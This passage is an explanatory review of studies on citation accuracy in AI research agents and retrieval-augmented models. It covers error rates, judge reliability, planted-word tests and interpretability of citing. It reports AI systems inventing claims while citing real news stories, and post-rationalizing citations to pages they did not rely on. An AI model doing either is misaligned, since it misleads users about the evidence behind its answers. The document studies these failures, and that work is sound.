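| Uncited output | The notes credit the *Courier* for the 14 taps, but the report has no citation |
| Insufficient citations | The report combines facts from the *Courier* and the council but cites only the *Courier* |

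For each system, the researchers used 20 questions and sampled up to 10 sentences per agent for each question. The table shows the share with an error.

| Text | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft chapters | None written | 61.6% | None written |
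| Orchestrator's final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The agents did best when they worked with one page at a time. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarised each page separately, while AI-Q's search tool summarised all the results of a search together. The choice of model also seems to matter. TrajectoryKit used a small open model for every agent, and 95% of the errors in its final reports were hallucinations. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, whose orchestrators used larger models, most errors in the final reports were citation problems.

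Hirsch and colleagues then traced errors in the final reports to the agents that made them. They attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors, 52.6% of MS-Agent's and all of TrajectoryKit's to the orchestrator. But their tracing starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first agent with an error. If the researcher and the orchestrator both made a mistake in the same sentence, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator.

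In one of the traced cases, AI-Q's search tool summarised articles about a new US Space Force office and added data-sharing commitments that none of the articles mentioned. The researcher repeated the claim in its notes with links to the articles. The orchestrator put a shorter version in the final report and kept the links, so the report cited real news stories for an invented claim.

The study also tested two simple fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. The other replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages themselves. Each raised the share of statements with adequate citations from about 65% to 70% without lowering the quality of the reports. The standard errors were three to four points, so some of the gain could be chance.

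### Automatic judges and human checks

The studies by Onweller and colleagues and by Hirsch and colleagues both relied on AI judges, so a judge's mistakes could change their results. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to calibrate their judge but don't report how often its verdicts matched human verdicts.

Hirsch and colleagues do. Two people labelled each of 50 sentences, and a third settled any disagreements. The automatic method chose the same label as the people 76% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

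κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The automatic method's agreement with the people's final labels was 0.62, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.71. Some of the method's disagreements therefore probably come from sentences that people also find hard to judge.

The check covered only 50 sentences, so the true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from 64% to 88%. All 50 came from AI-Q, so the check doesn't show how well the method works on the other two systems. The judge was GPT-5 mini, which also wrote MS-Agent's notes and draft chapters, and AI judges can favour their own writing.

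Other automatic checkers make mistakes. Rao and colleagues cite one called SemanticCite, which was 84% accurate at classifying whether a source supported a claim. Another, CiteAudit, verified references with 97% accuracy on generated test cases but 90% on real ones.

Even a fairly good judge can produce a misleading rate:

measured support = true support × P(pass | supported) + (1 − true support) × P(pass | unsupported)

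Suppose a strict judge passes 70% of supported citations and 5% of unsupported ones. A model with a true support rate of 80% would then score 57%, close to GPT-5.2's score. These percentages are invented, but without an agreement rate for the judge, nobody can rule out an error of this size. Comparisons between models are safer, as long as the judge makes similar mistakes on all of them.

### Planting words in another passage

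Comparing an answer with its cited page can't show whether the model relied on that page, because the reader sees the same answer and link either way. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, count a citation as faithful only if the page both supports the claim and causally affected it. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a page that agrees.

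To look for it, they planted words in the passages that a model received:

1. They gave Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, a question and five short Wikipedia passages.
2. They took a phrase that the model had cited, usually about four tokens long, and added it to a passage that the model hadn't cited for that phrase.
3. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for the phrase.

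One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited the Nixon passage as well as the two it had cited before.

The researchers left out about a third of the tests because the phrase didn't reappear in the second answer. The last column includes those tests and assumes that the planted words received no citation in any of them.

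| Passage with the planted words | Altered passage cited | Share | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage from another question | 116 of 936 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant passage that the model hadn't cited | 273 of 476 | 57% | 39% |
| Passage that the model had cited for something else | 290 of 525 | 55% | 35% |

Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The 57% is how often planted words attracted a citation under the most favourable conditions. The model's original citations may have been faithful, and in the *Rocky* example the model still included them.

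The researchers also checked whether the altered passages could have supported the answer. Given only the altered passage, the model produced the phrase 14% to 21% of the time, compared with 30% to 43% when given passages it had originally cited. Most of the altered passages therefore probably didn't contain the answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), reported the same planting results without this check.

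### Repeating the test with a control

In September 2026 Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test and added a control. They compared how often a model cited a passage with and without the planted words:

effect of planting = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | no words planted)

For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the control rate is zero, because removing the planted words restores the original text and the model was set up to always give the same answer to the same text. The control therefore doesn't change the result for these passages. For passages taken from another question, the control rate was only 0.2%.

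The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. If any citation counts, models cited 79% to 90% of these passages after planting. Without the planted words they cited all of them, because the researchers had picked passages that the answer already cited. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the planted claim, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues describe using this stricter count, so the control doesn't cancel out their 55%.

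The new estimate for relevant, uncited passages is still much lower than the old one, even on the same set of questions.

| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Command R+, 104 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
| Citations allowed | Several for one phrase | Exactly one per sentence |
| Tests counted | Only if the phrase reappeared | All |
| Altered passage cited | 57% | 14% |

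The number of citations allowed may explain much of the gap. Command R+ could add the altered passage to its list, but Qwen2.5 could cite it only by dropping its original citation, which it sometimes did. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, Qwen2.5 first cited an article about Heath Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, it cited the summary instead.

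The rate also depended on the question set. It was 9% to 15% on three sets based on Wikipedia and 3% on one based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia result as one citation in seven, but their counts come to 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight.

Both studies measure how easily matching words attract a citation. They don't measure how many everyday citations are unfaithful, because ordinary pages don't have planted words. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge another possible explanation for their result. The model was told to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the planted words, so citing it could count as following instructions.

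Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. Two followed the planted words about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often on the web pages. This makes sense, because the training rewarded correct answers regardless of which passage the agent cited. But the agents couldn't run their own searches in this test, so they may behave differently in normal use.

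### How one small model decides to cite

In June 2026 van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as it decided whether to add a citation. They asked it for the capital of Uganda, once with a document containing the answer and once with an unrelated document. Then they copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other and measured whether it became more likely to write "[", which starts a citation, or a full stop:

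score = (preference after copying − preference with the unrelated document) ÷ (preference with the right document − preference with the unrelated document)

A score of 1 means that the copied values fully restored the preference for a citation.

The model seemed to detect that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. Copying the internal values for "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The values for the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than expected. The researchers suggest that the model may use partly separate processes to produce the answer and to determine whether to cite.

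That would help explain why planted words attract citations, but the evidence is limited. The researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. The unrelated documents also had the same form as the right ones. For example, one might give the capital of a different country. Comparing country names is enough to tell those documents apart. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

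The parts of the model that they identified affect citations. Strengthening some of them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations. On harder questions with several documents, strengthening them raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. Weakening other parts removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.

### A supported citation to an unsourced copy

If the chatbot took its number from the blog that repeated the *Courier*'s claim without credit, a citation to the blog would pass all four checks, but it would lead the reader to a page that gives no source for the number.

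Word matching could make this more common. If four planted words can get an episode summary cited, a blog that repeats a whole sentence from the *Courier* may be cited too. Neither planting study tested copies like this, which do support the claim.

Chaganti's experiment shows how a support score can fail to detect that a model chose the wrong source. Each of the 63 tasks came from a published paper, whose references counted as the right sources. The model sometimes received those sources and sometimes had to use whatever a search found.

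| | Given the right papers | Used search results |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the cited paper supports | 58% | 58% |
| Share of the right papers that the model cited | 60% | 40% |

The rate of support was the same in both cases according to one automatic judge and roughly equal according to a second, even though about a third of the papers cited from search results weren't on the reference list. No person checked for support.

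A reference list doesn't always lead to the first source either, because a paper may cite a review instead of the original experiment. None of the studies above traced claims to their origin. The Tow Center's test came closer, since its researchers knew which article each excerpt came from and could see when a tool credited a copy.

A test with ordinary questions would need claims whose original source is known. Researchers could publish an invented fact about a fictional town on one website and copies on several others, some with a link to the original and some without. They could then ask AI tools about the fact and count how often the tools cited the original page. If a copy had a link, a tool could follow it to the original. If not, the tool would have to search for earlier pages with the same fact and compare their dates, and the earliest page it found might still be a copy.
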